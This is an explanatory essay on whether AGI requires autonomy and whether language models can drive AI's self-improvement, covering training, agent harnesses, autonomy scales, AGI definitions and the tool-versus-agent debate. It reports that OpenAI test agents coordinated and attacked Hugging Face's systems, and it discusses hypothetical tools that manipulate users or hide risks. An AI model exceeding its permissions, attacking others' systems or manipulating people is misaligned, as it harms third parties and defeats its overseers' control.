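# Whether AGI requires full autonomy, and whether language models can drive AI's self-improvement

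## Language models, agents and the work of building AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about where that threshold lies, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks AI has already reached it, according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the next round of building. Both ideas developed around an imagined machine that pursues its goals with nobody directing it. That picture led to two claims that people often treat as one: that an AGI has to act on its own, and that AI can begin to improve itself only once such a machine exists.

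Companies went on to build a different kind of system, the large language model (LLM), which predicts text and underlies ChatGPT and Claude. People direct LLMs, and developers use them to write code for later models. Whether this already counts as AI improving itself, and how far it could go, depends a good deal on how these models are created and what work goes into building them.

### How training produces a language model

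An LLM is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). How it computes those probabilities depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers also published the data and code, comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Path to Staff's *How a Pile of Random Numbers Learns to Talk* cites industry estimates that frontier models, the most capable of their day, have trillions.

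The model's weights start at random values, so at first it produces gibberish. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting text. A training program takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, hides the next token, and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the right token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats the process for months on thousands of chips. Nobody has to label the examples, because the passage contains the answer. Since the collection includes proofs, software and legal argument, learning grammar lowers the penalty only so far, and further gains come from learning the regularities of the subject matter.

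A pretrained model continues text, so if it is given an exam question, it may well produce another exam question instead of an answer. Developers fix this in post-training, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the environmental cost of developing Olmo 3, gives the order of the stages. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and trains the model on worked examples of requests and good responses. Direct preference optimisation then uses pairs of answers to the same request and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes last and does not require example answers for the model to copy.

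That last stage runs as two programs. A generator has the current model write attempts at a problem, and a trainer updates the weights according to how the attempts scored. The scores come from a verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a comparison with a known result. In common versions of the method, the trainer compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. The trainer then makes the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less probable. If all eight pass, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. For this reason, the Olmo 3 developers removed problems that their model solved too often.

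Reinforcement of this kind rewards a correct result whether or not it resembles anything a person wrote, so it comes up often in disputes about whether a model can surpass its human sources. Its limit is that something must check the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that training on a model's own output works where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code, and degrades where they can't.

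Existing models already help build new ones. The Olmo 3 developers used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate synthetic training data and filter problems for the later stages. Some of what goes into a new model is therefore computer-generated rather than written by people.

### From model to agent

A finished model does nothing until software sends it text, and it stops when its reply ends. For tasks with many steps, developers wrap the model in a harness, which is software that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. Chen and colleagues consider a model an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once.

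OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes such a harness for Codex, the company's software-writing agent, and ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives an example of what it does. A user asks for a fix to a bug in a program's login code. The harness sends the model this request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a command to open a file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input, and the model then outputs a command to run the existing tests. The harness runs them and returns the failures. Through the harness, the model then edits the code, reruns the tests, corrects the code's formatting and runs the tests one last time. The loop ends when the model produces a final version.

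At every turn the model takes in text and produces more, as it did in pretraining. Its weights stay the same throughout. Information carries over from one step to the next only because the harness puts it back into the input, and since a model can take in only so much text at once, the harness also has to manage what stays, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains.

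The harness manages permissions and determines when the loop ends. A developer can set it to wait for a person's approval before each command, or to run all night, without changing the model. How independently an agent works therefore depends partly on a setting in ordinary software. It also depends on the model, because a weak one left running all night will mostly accumulate errors. The harness is also text that anyone can edit, including the agent, and Chen and colleagues call an agent's edits to its own harness the most concrete form in which it rewrites itself.

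### What it takes to build a frontier model

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, government and universities. They divide the core work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, find bugs, make things run faster and assemble datasets. Put in the order in which a model comes together, the work looks roughly like this:

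| Step | The part that is text and code | The part that is not |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Hypotheses, plans, reading of earlier work | Judgement about which ideas deserve scarce computing time |
| Data | Programs that collect, filter and generate text; problems with checkers | Deals with owners of material; chips for generation |
| Training code | Nearly all of it | Chips to test it on |
| Experiments | The code, the logs, the analysis | Chips and waiting time; judgement about what an odd result means |
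| Large training run | Launch scripts and monitoring | Chips and electricity on a very large scale, for months |
| Post-training | Example answers, preference pairs, checkable tasks | Chips; choices about how the model ought to behave |
| Evaluation | Test questions, grading programs, reports | Judgement about what to measure and whether to release |

Building a language model involves many components, as *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models of that name, shows. The release covers the "model flow", meaning every stage, saved version, piece of data and software dependency that went into the result. The developers created new datasets for every stage, a new suite of tests for pretrained models and a new framework for reinforcement learning. All of these are files, which an LLM can read and write, so in principle it could contribute to any of them.

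Building AI also requires hardware, which nobody can download. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report. A single chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 8,000 years to do this, and 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months. Somebody has to raise the money, buy or rent the chips, and power them. Toner and colleagues count these functions as part of the overall process, though outside the core research. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives an example of a more mundane obstacle, negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that no one has digitised.

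Unlike a chip, a decision to run one experiment and drop another is text, so a language model can produce it. The decision also has to be good, though, and one bad choice about a large run can waste months. AISI's *Technical primer*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose and test ideas of their own. For now, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. That division of work has changed before. The Hindustan Times article notes that designing new algorithms looked like one of the safer human jobs until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

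### From the ultraintelligent machine to the text predictor

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI could build better AI. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop that condition, but the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept it when he quoted the passage (Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*).

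The argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) assumes more than it needs. The inference depends only on skill at designing machines, so a system that was superb at this and hopeless at poetry would be enough. The phrase "could design" also leaves open who asks for the design and who pays for the factory. Good seems to have assumed that people would no longer be involved. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, on principles he declined to guess.

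Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described a more specific version of the loop with his "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines this as an AGI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention, so the definition includes generality, self-modification and independence from people. Yudkowsky's original account was more gradual. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) contrasts human culture, where knowledge accumulates but the brain stays the same, with a seed AI, where each improvement also improves the improver. But he expected human programmers to dominate the early stages, including one in which the AI has taken over a significant portion of the work but almost all overall progress still comes from the programmers' creativity. AISI describes something similar. Yudkowsky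 also held that an AI need not equal a human in general before it starts to improve on a programmer's work. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, had already done this in a narrow way for decades.

He did not foresee that an AI's intelligence would lie mostly in its weights. A seed AI reads its own source code, understands it and writes a better version, but an LLM depends on billions of weights that no one wrote and that neither people nor models can revise line by line. An LLM that helps to improve AI mostly works on the training code, data, tests and harness. Producing a new model then takes another training run in a data centre, and so far a company has to decide to pay for it.

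Good (1962) asked whether people could program a computer effectively in ordinary typed language. He thought this would become possible if and only if nearly perfect machine translation did. People at AI companies now program in ordinary language every day. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, as Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports. But Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no system disclosed to the public sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

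### Two questions, four positions

One question is whether a system must act without human direction in order to count as an AGI. It is partly a matter of definition and partly a matter of whether broad intellectual skill can exist in something that works only when asked. The other question is whether language models can drive the improvement of AI while people still direct the work, and this one is about laboratories, chips and measured progress. The experts whom Toner and colleagues brought together divided mainly over the pace and reach of automation: one cluster expected rapid progress towards highly automated research, the other slower progress and an early plateau. A person in either cluster could hold either view of what an AGI is. That leaves four combinations:

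- AGI requires autonomy, but language models can drive improvement before it arrives. Self-improvement then comes first, and systems that nobody would call AGI speed up the research that leads to one.
- AGI requires autonomy, and self-improvement has to wait for it. This is nearest to the seed-AI definition. Today's models are better compilers, and the loop begins when an independent machine takes over the research.
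- AGI does not require autonomy, and language models can drive improvement. Both could then come about with people in charge of every project, and the lack of an independent machine would be no evidence that either was far off.
- AGI does not require autonomy, but language models cannot drive improvement. A system might match people at most intellectual tasks on request, while AI went on advancing at the pace of human judgement and new chips, or until a different kind of AI came along.

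## What autonomy means, and whether general intelligence requires it

Two of these four positions make autonomy part of AGI and two leave it out. Which is right depends on what autonomy is, and people use the word for at least four different things:

- Finishing long tasks without help. An agent that receives a request on Monday and delivers working software on Friday, with no questions in between, has a good deal of this.
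- Choosing its own goals. The philosopher Michael Wheeler takes "autonomous" to mean self-governing. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, finds the most vivid form of unease about autonomous AI in the vision of a superintelligence that generates its own goals, far removed from ours.
- Having permission to act unsupervised. A company can let an agent send payments by itself, or make it wait for a signature.
- Keeping itself running and learning over time. People do both as a matter of course: they earn a living, and most are better at their jobs in the second year than in the first.

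A system can have one of these without the others. A thermostat has permission to run the heating all winter but can do nothing else. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, may keep itself running for years without learning anything. Conversely, a model could in principle learn from its work every night in a data centre whose staff could switch it off at any moment.

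### Two scales of autonomy

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed six levels of autonomy, from a person working without AI to an AI working without a person. It describes the AI's role at each level, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI's part | Feng and colleagues: the user's part |
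|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: a person does everything | (no equivalent) |
| 1 | Tool: a person controls the task and automates small pieces of it | Operator: plans and decides, and gets help on request |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Collaborator: an equal partner in setting goals and dividing tasks | Consultant: gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and works |
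| 4 | Expert: leads the work, with guidance from a person | Approver: deals with obstacles and signs off risky actions |
| 5 | Agent: works fully autonomously | Observer: reads the logs and has an emergency off-switch |

The rows match only roughly, and the names can be misleading. For example, "consultant" refers to a machine in the left-hand scale but to a person in the right-hand one.

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five roles with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its tools and the computer it works on also stay the same. An operator decides to search for reports first and look at data later, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents when asked. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis. A consultant can comment on the plan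 and the findings but can't take over, and the agent asks which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs a password or a decision confirmed, such as the format of the report. An observer can only read the logs or stop the task while the agent works, and receives a finished report at the end.

Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision because the agent's abilities are the same in every version. They define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intended it to work without its user. A very capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it has to consult someone before each action, while a weak one that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Giving an agent more tools increases its agency, regardless of who supervises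 it.

Morris and colleagues reach a similar view through a different argument. They hold that more capable systems can work more independently, but that people still choose how much autonomy to give them. They compare this to driving, since even when a car can drive itself anywhere, learners will have to drive it themselves to learn, and some people will keep driving because they enjoy it. They also estimated how capable a system must be for each level of autonomy, and thought full autonomy would probably require one that outperforms 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. So capability and autonomy go together in practice, but a company could build an AGI and still use it only as a tool.

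### What the definitions of AGI require

Morris and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that rival the human brain and are "usable" wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Calling the systems "usable" implies that they have a user, so the term did not originally require a machine to be independent.

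The best-known definition of AGI that does mention autonomy comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which Morris and colleagues quote: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" could mean that the systems can do the work without help, or that people let them. The second reading is odd because a system would stop being an AGI if a law required a human signature on every decision, even though the system itself hadn't changed.

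Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early days, remembers a definition of AGI that didn't mention autonomy. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was "a system you could go to" that could do any economically valuable task at human performance or better (Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). People go to a system with a request, so a system could meet this definition without acting on its own initiative.

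Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of 2007 looks like the one most committed to autonomy, because it is about agents acting in environments. They measure an agent's intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent, π, is any rule that turns everything observed so far into a next action. An environment, μ, is a program that takes in those actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all such programs that a computer could run, with the total reward in each capped at 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the weighted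 sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments in E. Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program.

This formula requires very little of an "agent." A system that only answers exam questions would qualify, with the questions as its environment and each answer as an action. To score high, though, an agent must be good at learning from experience how an unfamiliar environment behaves, and at acting on what it learns without help. Its goal comes from outside, as reward, and staying in operation matters only where a shutdown would reduce that reward.

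Legg also worked with Morris and others on the levels of AGI, which rate systems on performance and generality and leave autonomy to a separate scale. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and the "Expert" and "Exceptional" levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles. Morris and colleagues based their approach on a review of nine earlier definitions, and two of their principles are relevant to autonomy. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works internally, and it should concern potential rather than deployment, because legal or ethical worries might prevent a capable system from being used. They do count two abilities related to autonomy as prerequisites for AGI, which are learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help.

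*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems out of 100, with up to ten points for each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that shaped most clinical intelligence tests. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 for reasoning about new problems. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage. The memory tests cover recalling the gist of a story, reproducing a sequence exactly after a delay, and continuing to apply a user's correction without a reminder.

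Because the points are added together, a system could score 90 with no long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that points for speed can make up for a zero in memory, and doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with geometric means, which multiply the scores together, so one score near zero greatly lowers the result. GPT-5's two scores for retrieving memories, 67% for fluency and 0% for avoiding made-up answers, have an ordinary average of 33.5% and a geometric mean of 0.1%.

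The definitions need different kinds of autonomy:

| Definition | Finishing long tasks without help | Choosing its own goals | Permission to act unsupervised | Keeping itself running and learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Yes, where valuable work takes long | No | Only if "highly autonomous" refers to permission | Learning, as far as jobs depend on it |
| Legg and Hutter | Yes | No | No | Learning; staying in operation only where reward depends on it |
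| Morris and colleagues | Yes, for most tasks that skilled adults can do | No | No | Learning new skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Very little, since most of the tests are short | No | No | Learning, for 10 points in 100 |

None of them requires a system to choose its own goals, although that is the sense of autonomy closest to the popular picture of an independent machine. Hendrycks and colleagues give that machine a separate name, "Self-Sustaining AI", and define it as AI that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They also define a "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research and development without people. They note that strategically important kinds of AI like these can arrive before or after AGI, so their definition of AGI does not imply that self-improvement must come after it.

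Some looser definitions of AGI require only the ability to work on long tasks. *2026*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, declares that AGI has arrived because agents that can work for long stretches are "functionally AGI". By that standard, memory between tasks and independence matter little.

### The case that autonomy is the missing ingredient

nostalgebraist (2022), in *Autonomy the missing AGI ingredient*, a forum essay by a pseudonymous writer, proposed "autonomy" as a tentative name for a cluster of abilities that any AGI should have and that machine learning had neglected. One is to retain or forget information and skills over long periods in a way that serves the system's goals. Karpathy's argument in 2025 is more practical and centres on continual learning, which means building steadily on past knowledge as new experience comes in. Put together, their reasoning has four premises.

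The case for requiring autonomy starts from the idea that an AGI should be able to fill a role, not just answer questions. Karpathy says to think of an agent as an employee or an intern, and he pointed out that nobody would hire a model of October 2025 as one. One objection is that this builds the conclusion into the definition. Much intellectual work comes as separate problems, and it would be strange to call a system narrow if it could solve all of them. Karpathy would reply that jobs involve more than their most visible problems. Computer vision became very good at reading medical images, yet the number of radiologists kept growing, because the work is messy and includes dealing with patients. Someone who defines AGI by cognitive abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, can accept this point about jobs and keep the definition.

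The next step in the argument is that filling a role requires learning on the job. Patel (2025) complained that an LLM may start out better than the average person at a task but doesn't improve, because there is no way to give it lasting high-level feedback. Karpathy says that a person builds up something like a context window (the text a model can take in at once) during the day, and that the brain distils part of it into its own connections during sleep. He thinks models lack this second phase, so they begin each new window from nothing.

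One reply is to make the context window longer. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, by Patel, makes the case that if new employees take six months to become useful, perhaps those six months could go into the context. This could take a lot of memory. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel gave figures for Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3. Its training stored about 0.07 bits in the weights for every token it processed, whereas each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, about 35 million times as much. Suppose an employee reads and writes 50,000 tokens on each of 125 working days. That makes 6.25 million tokens, or 2 terabytes at Llama 3's rate, for one employee. Some designs need less memory, so this figure illustrates the difficulty but doesn't prove that the idea can't work. Keeping information in the context also has an advantage. Karpathy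 compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and says that whatever is in the context is directly available to the model. For a task that lasts an afternoon, the context may well be the better place to keep what the model learns.

Developers also have the harness save notes in files and load them back into the context later. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after July 2026, describes this as the only kind of continual learning that agents currently have, and calls it clumsy. It gives the invented example of a model that ends an answer about fruit flies by connecting them to the user's job search. Hendrycks and colleagues call reliance on long contexts a "capability contortion", in which strength in one ability covers for weakness in another, and argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They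 wrote that a year ago, and the limit has probably moved since. Notes work best for facts that are easy to write down, and much of what an employee learns in six months is not.

A further premise is that current training methods don't produce this kind of learning. According to nostalgebraist, nobody had really tried to make them do so. A released model's weights stay fixed by design, so blaming it for a lack of autonomy is "more like a category mistake". Even reinforcement learning usually stops when performance peaks, and it seldom has a model learn one thing after another while keeping the earlier ones. Patel suggested to Karpathy that the ability might emerge anyway. Pretraining produced models that can learn from examples in their context, though nobody designed them to, and training across many sessions might similarly reward a model for saving what it will need later. Karpathy doubted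 this because the model would still start every session with an empty context window.

Karpathy's doubts about agents in general did not last long. By early 2026 he thought they had crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. One agent, he said, built a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, solving problems as it went, a job that would earlier have taken him a weekend (The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*). The forum essay is also out of date, since developers now routinely train models on long tasks. But these gains are in finishing tasks without help, and an agent that works well for half an hour or a day may still carry only its notes over to the next task.

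Finally, the argument holds only if the missing ability is hard to add. One commenter on the forum essay thought that the hard part is making an AI truly intelligent, and that autonomy is then a trivial modification, much as it takes little work to build a chatbot that knows today's date. A harness can insert the date, but storing new knowledge in the weights is harder because of catastrophic forgetting, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. A neural network spreads everything it has learned over the same weights, so a change that stores something new damages what was there before. The brain seems to avoid this by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, and the neocortex, which changes more slowly.

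Researchers disagree about how serious the obstacle is. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He also thinks LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he has a stake in both claims because he founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Patel expects gradual progress, with a first version fairly soon and human-level learning after perhaps another five to ten years. Pathways AI's account suggests that the problem was still unsolved by the summer of 2026, at least in publicly available products.

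The four premises make a good case that memory is missing, but they have much less bearing on goals or independence. Another commenter on the essay distinguished memory from agency, suggesting that continuous training or a record of past episodes might let GPT-3 write a coherent novel, plausibly without making it any more of an agent.

Others have made stronger claims. In *Autonomy for AGI*, one of the commentaries collected in *Cognitive architectures and autonomy* (edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012), Cristiano Castelfranchi endorsed the view that autonomy is "a key concept for general intelligent systems". Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, argues that giving AGI the autonomy and general capability people hope for would mean recreating the condition of an organism, to which things matter because it depends on its environment. He doubts that this is feasible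 or even desirable. Language models are evidence against the part of this view that ties broad capability to having needs, since they have become capable across a wide range of subjects with nothing at stake for them.

### The case that autonomy is a matter of deployment

The rival argument starts from Feng and colleagues' example, which shows that the same agent can work under an operator or an observer. Morris and colleagues hold that general intelligence lies in what a system can do. If both are right, changing how a system is supervised can neither make it an AGI nor stop it from being one.

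A weak agent left to itself still won't finish the job, which complicates the example. Feng and colleagues' proposed test of autonomy, which they call an assisted evaluation, illustrates this. Testers set a pass mark and run the agent alone. If it fails, they run it again with a person who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who gives advice, and so on until it passes. If the pass mark is 80% and the agent scores 55% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice, it gets level 3, with the user as consultant. But a better model in the same harness might pass alone and get level 5, so the test measures skill, even though Feng and colleagues define autonomy by what the designers intended.

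The help an agent needs is therefore different from the supervision people impose on it, and "level of autonomy" can refer to either. The deployment argument is sound for supervision, but it fails for finishing long tasks without help, because that is mostly a capability and nobody can switch it on.

Developers can also control an agent's autonomy through permissions only if the agent stays within them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pathways AI describes how 1,200 of the agents had coordinated through a message board, with leaders emerging among them. OpenAI had not chosen that level of autonomy. The incident shows that capable agents can take more freedom than their developers meant to give them, but it hardly shows that AGI requires freedom from supervision.

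Another objection is that nobody can know whether a system has the "potential" to run a six-month project if it has never been allowed to run one. Morris and colleagues think that a demonstration is enough and that the system need not be deployed in the open world, so testers could use a closed environment. That is practical for tasks that take a few hours, but by the end of a six-month trial the developer will probably have replaced the model. This makes AGI harder to confirm, but it is not a reason to count permission as part of intelligence.

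The deployment argument is weakest on learning. Fixed weights would also be a setting if a developer could retrain a model each night on the day's conversations and reliably add skills without damaging old ones. Developers won't have that option until there is a good enough remedy for catastrophic forgetting.

### Three hard cases

Imagine a consultant who answers questions in medicine, law and engineering as well as the leading specialists do, but never volunteers anything. Nobody would deny that she has general intelligence, so it can't require initiative or working towards goals of one's own. Now suppose that she also forgets each client when a meeting ends. She still answers self-contained questions just as well, but a client whose case lasts a year has to brief her from the beginning every time, and she never learns from how her earlier advice turned out. She would lose ten points under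 Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring. Morris and colleagues would probably not call her an AGI, because she can't acquire new skills. Whether she matches people across "most intellectual tasks" depends on how many of those tasks take a year.

In discussions of AI, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. A script of about ten lines can turn an oracle into an agent by running a bare version of the Codex loop. The script repeatedly prompts the oracle for the next step towards a goal, carries out that step and adds the result to a record, until the job is finished. Since the script contains no knowledge of the job, any skill the agent has must already have been in the oracle. It would therefore be odd to say that the script had turned a narrow intelligence into a general one.

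The pair might also fail because the oracle loses track of the plan or doesn't recognise a dead end. In that case, the oracle lacked an ability that single questions hadn't tested. The script adds repetition and permission to act. The goal still comes from the person who starts it, and nothing carries over to another job unless someone saves the record. People may have strong commercial reasons to write such scripts, but that doesn't change what the oracle could already do.

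Real harnesses do much more than this, and a recent dispute shows how much that can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, game-like environments that come without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and people can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing the model. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which favours no company's models, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the context.

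OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models and does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The Next Web ran the sceptical headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch that it was not unreasonable to believe we are now in the AGI era. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, replies that Astra may mark the start of such an era, but the public evidence doesn't yet show robust human-level intelligence across the full range of real life.

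Both scores are legitimate. Comparisons between Astra and a competitor's model should hold the harness constant, but a customer who wants to know what Astra can do for them should look at results from the harness they will use. The headline goes too far, though, because OpenAI's context management would not have solved the games without a model capable of playing them. The better harness also did not make Astra more autonomous in the sense of having more freedom or choosing its goals. Astra had to discover what counted as winning, but the designers of each game had already decided it.

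The result supports both sides of the missing-ingredient argument. The 37-point gap apparently came from how the software handled the context, which supports Karpathy and Patel in treating memory as a weak point. But software outside the weights closed that gap, which supports those who expect better context to be enough. How much credit the system deserves depends on whether the harness counts as part of it. Legg and Hutter's π covers whatever turns a history into actions, so it includes both the model and the harness, and Feng and colleagues also define an agent as the whole software system. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably consider the harness another contortion, because it makes up for something the model can't do. Both scores come from individual games, so neither indicates whether Astra could work something out today and use it next month.

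## Whether a highly capable system can remain a tool

If general intelligence doesn't depend on acting, developers could in principle build an AGI that only answers questions. But it might learn too little without acting, or customers might prefer a rival that carries out whole tasks. Researchers were arguing about this years before language models could do much, and the later development of those models provides evidence about some of their claims.

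### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in a critique of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. His example in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) is Google Maps, which considers possible routes, scores them on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick the driver, because it has no overall aim that doing so would serve.

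For him, the difference between a tool and an agent comes down to a single step. Both begin by computing

a* = the action a that maximises P(a), given the data D,

where P is whatever the user cares about, such as a short journey. An agent then carries out a*, whereas a tool displays a* with its likely results and the alternatives. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the execution can simply leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought this should be the default picture of AGI, since practically all existing software could run this way.

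Karnofsky applied the same idea to self-improvement. Others had told him that an AGI would come from an AI rewriting its own code, and that this process must produce an agent. He replied that people could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. Companies that use one model to write code for the next, with people starting each training run, do something close to this. But he expected the abilities needed for self-improvement to arrive with strong AGI or after it, which conflicts with the view that weaker systems can drive the process.

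Yudkowsky's reply focused on how a planner would find the best plan, which the word "maximises" leaves out. No program can check every possible plan. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that scored a billion of them a second would need about 3,000 years to score them all. A useful planner therefore needs clever ways to search, and sometimes it has to invent them. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists took some 30 years to develop a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves, so a planner that improved on their work would have to do original research and write its own code.

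He also doubted that displaying a plan would let people judge it. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reasons were a tree of billions of positions. Programmers could make the tool maximise the user's understanding as well, but it would then choose its words for their effect on the user. A participant in the discussion imagined a patient who asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

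*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) partly addresses manipulation by proposing that advice be optimised for its results assuming the client follows it. Suppose one plan would save 100 lives but the client has a 20% chance of accepting it, and another would save 60 with a 90% chance of acceptance. An adviser optimised for actual results recommends the second plan, which saves 54 lives in expectation compared with 20 for the first, and could do better still by hiding a plan's risks. An adviser optimised for results given acceptance recommends the first plan and gains nothing from persuasion. This doesn't help if the aim itself is badly specified, as in the patient's case. Drexler also expects competition to favour manipulative advisers if developers measure success by popularity.

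Yudkowsky argued that a planner of this kind would need much of the same difficult safety work as an agent. He did not claim that a tool was impossible, and he allowed that such a planner might be the best design.

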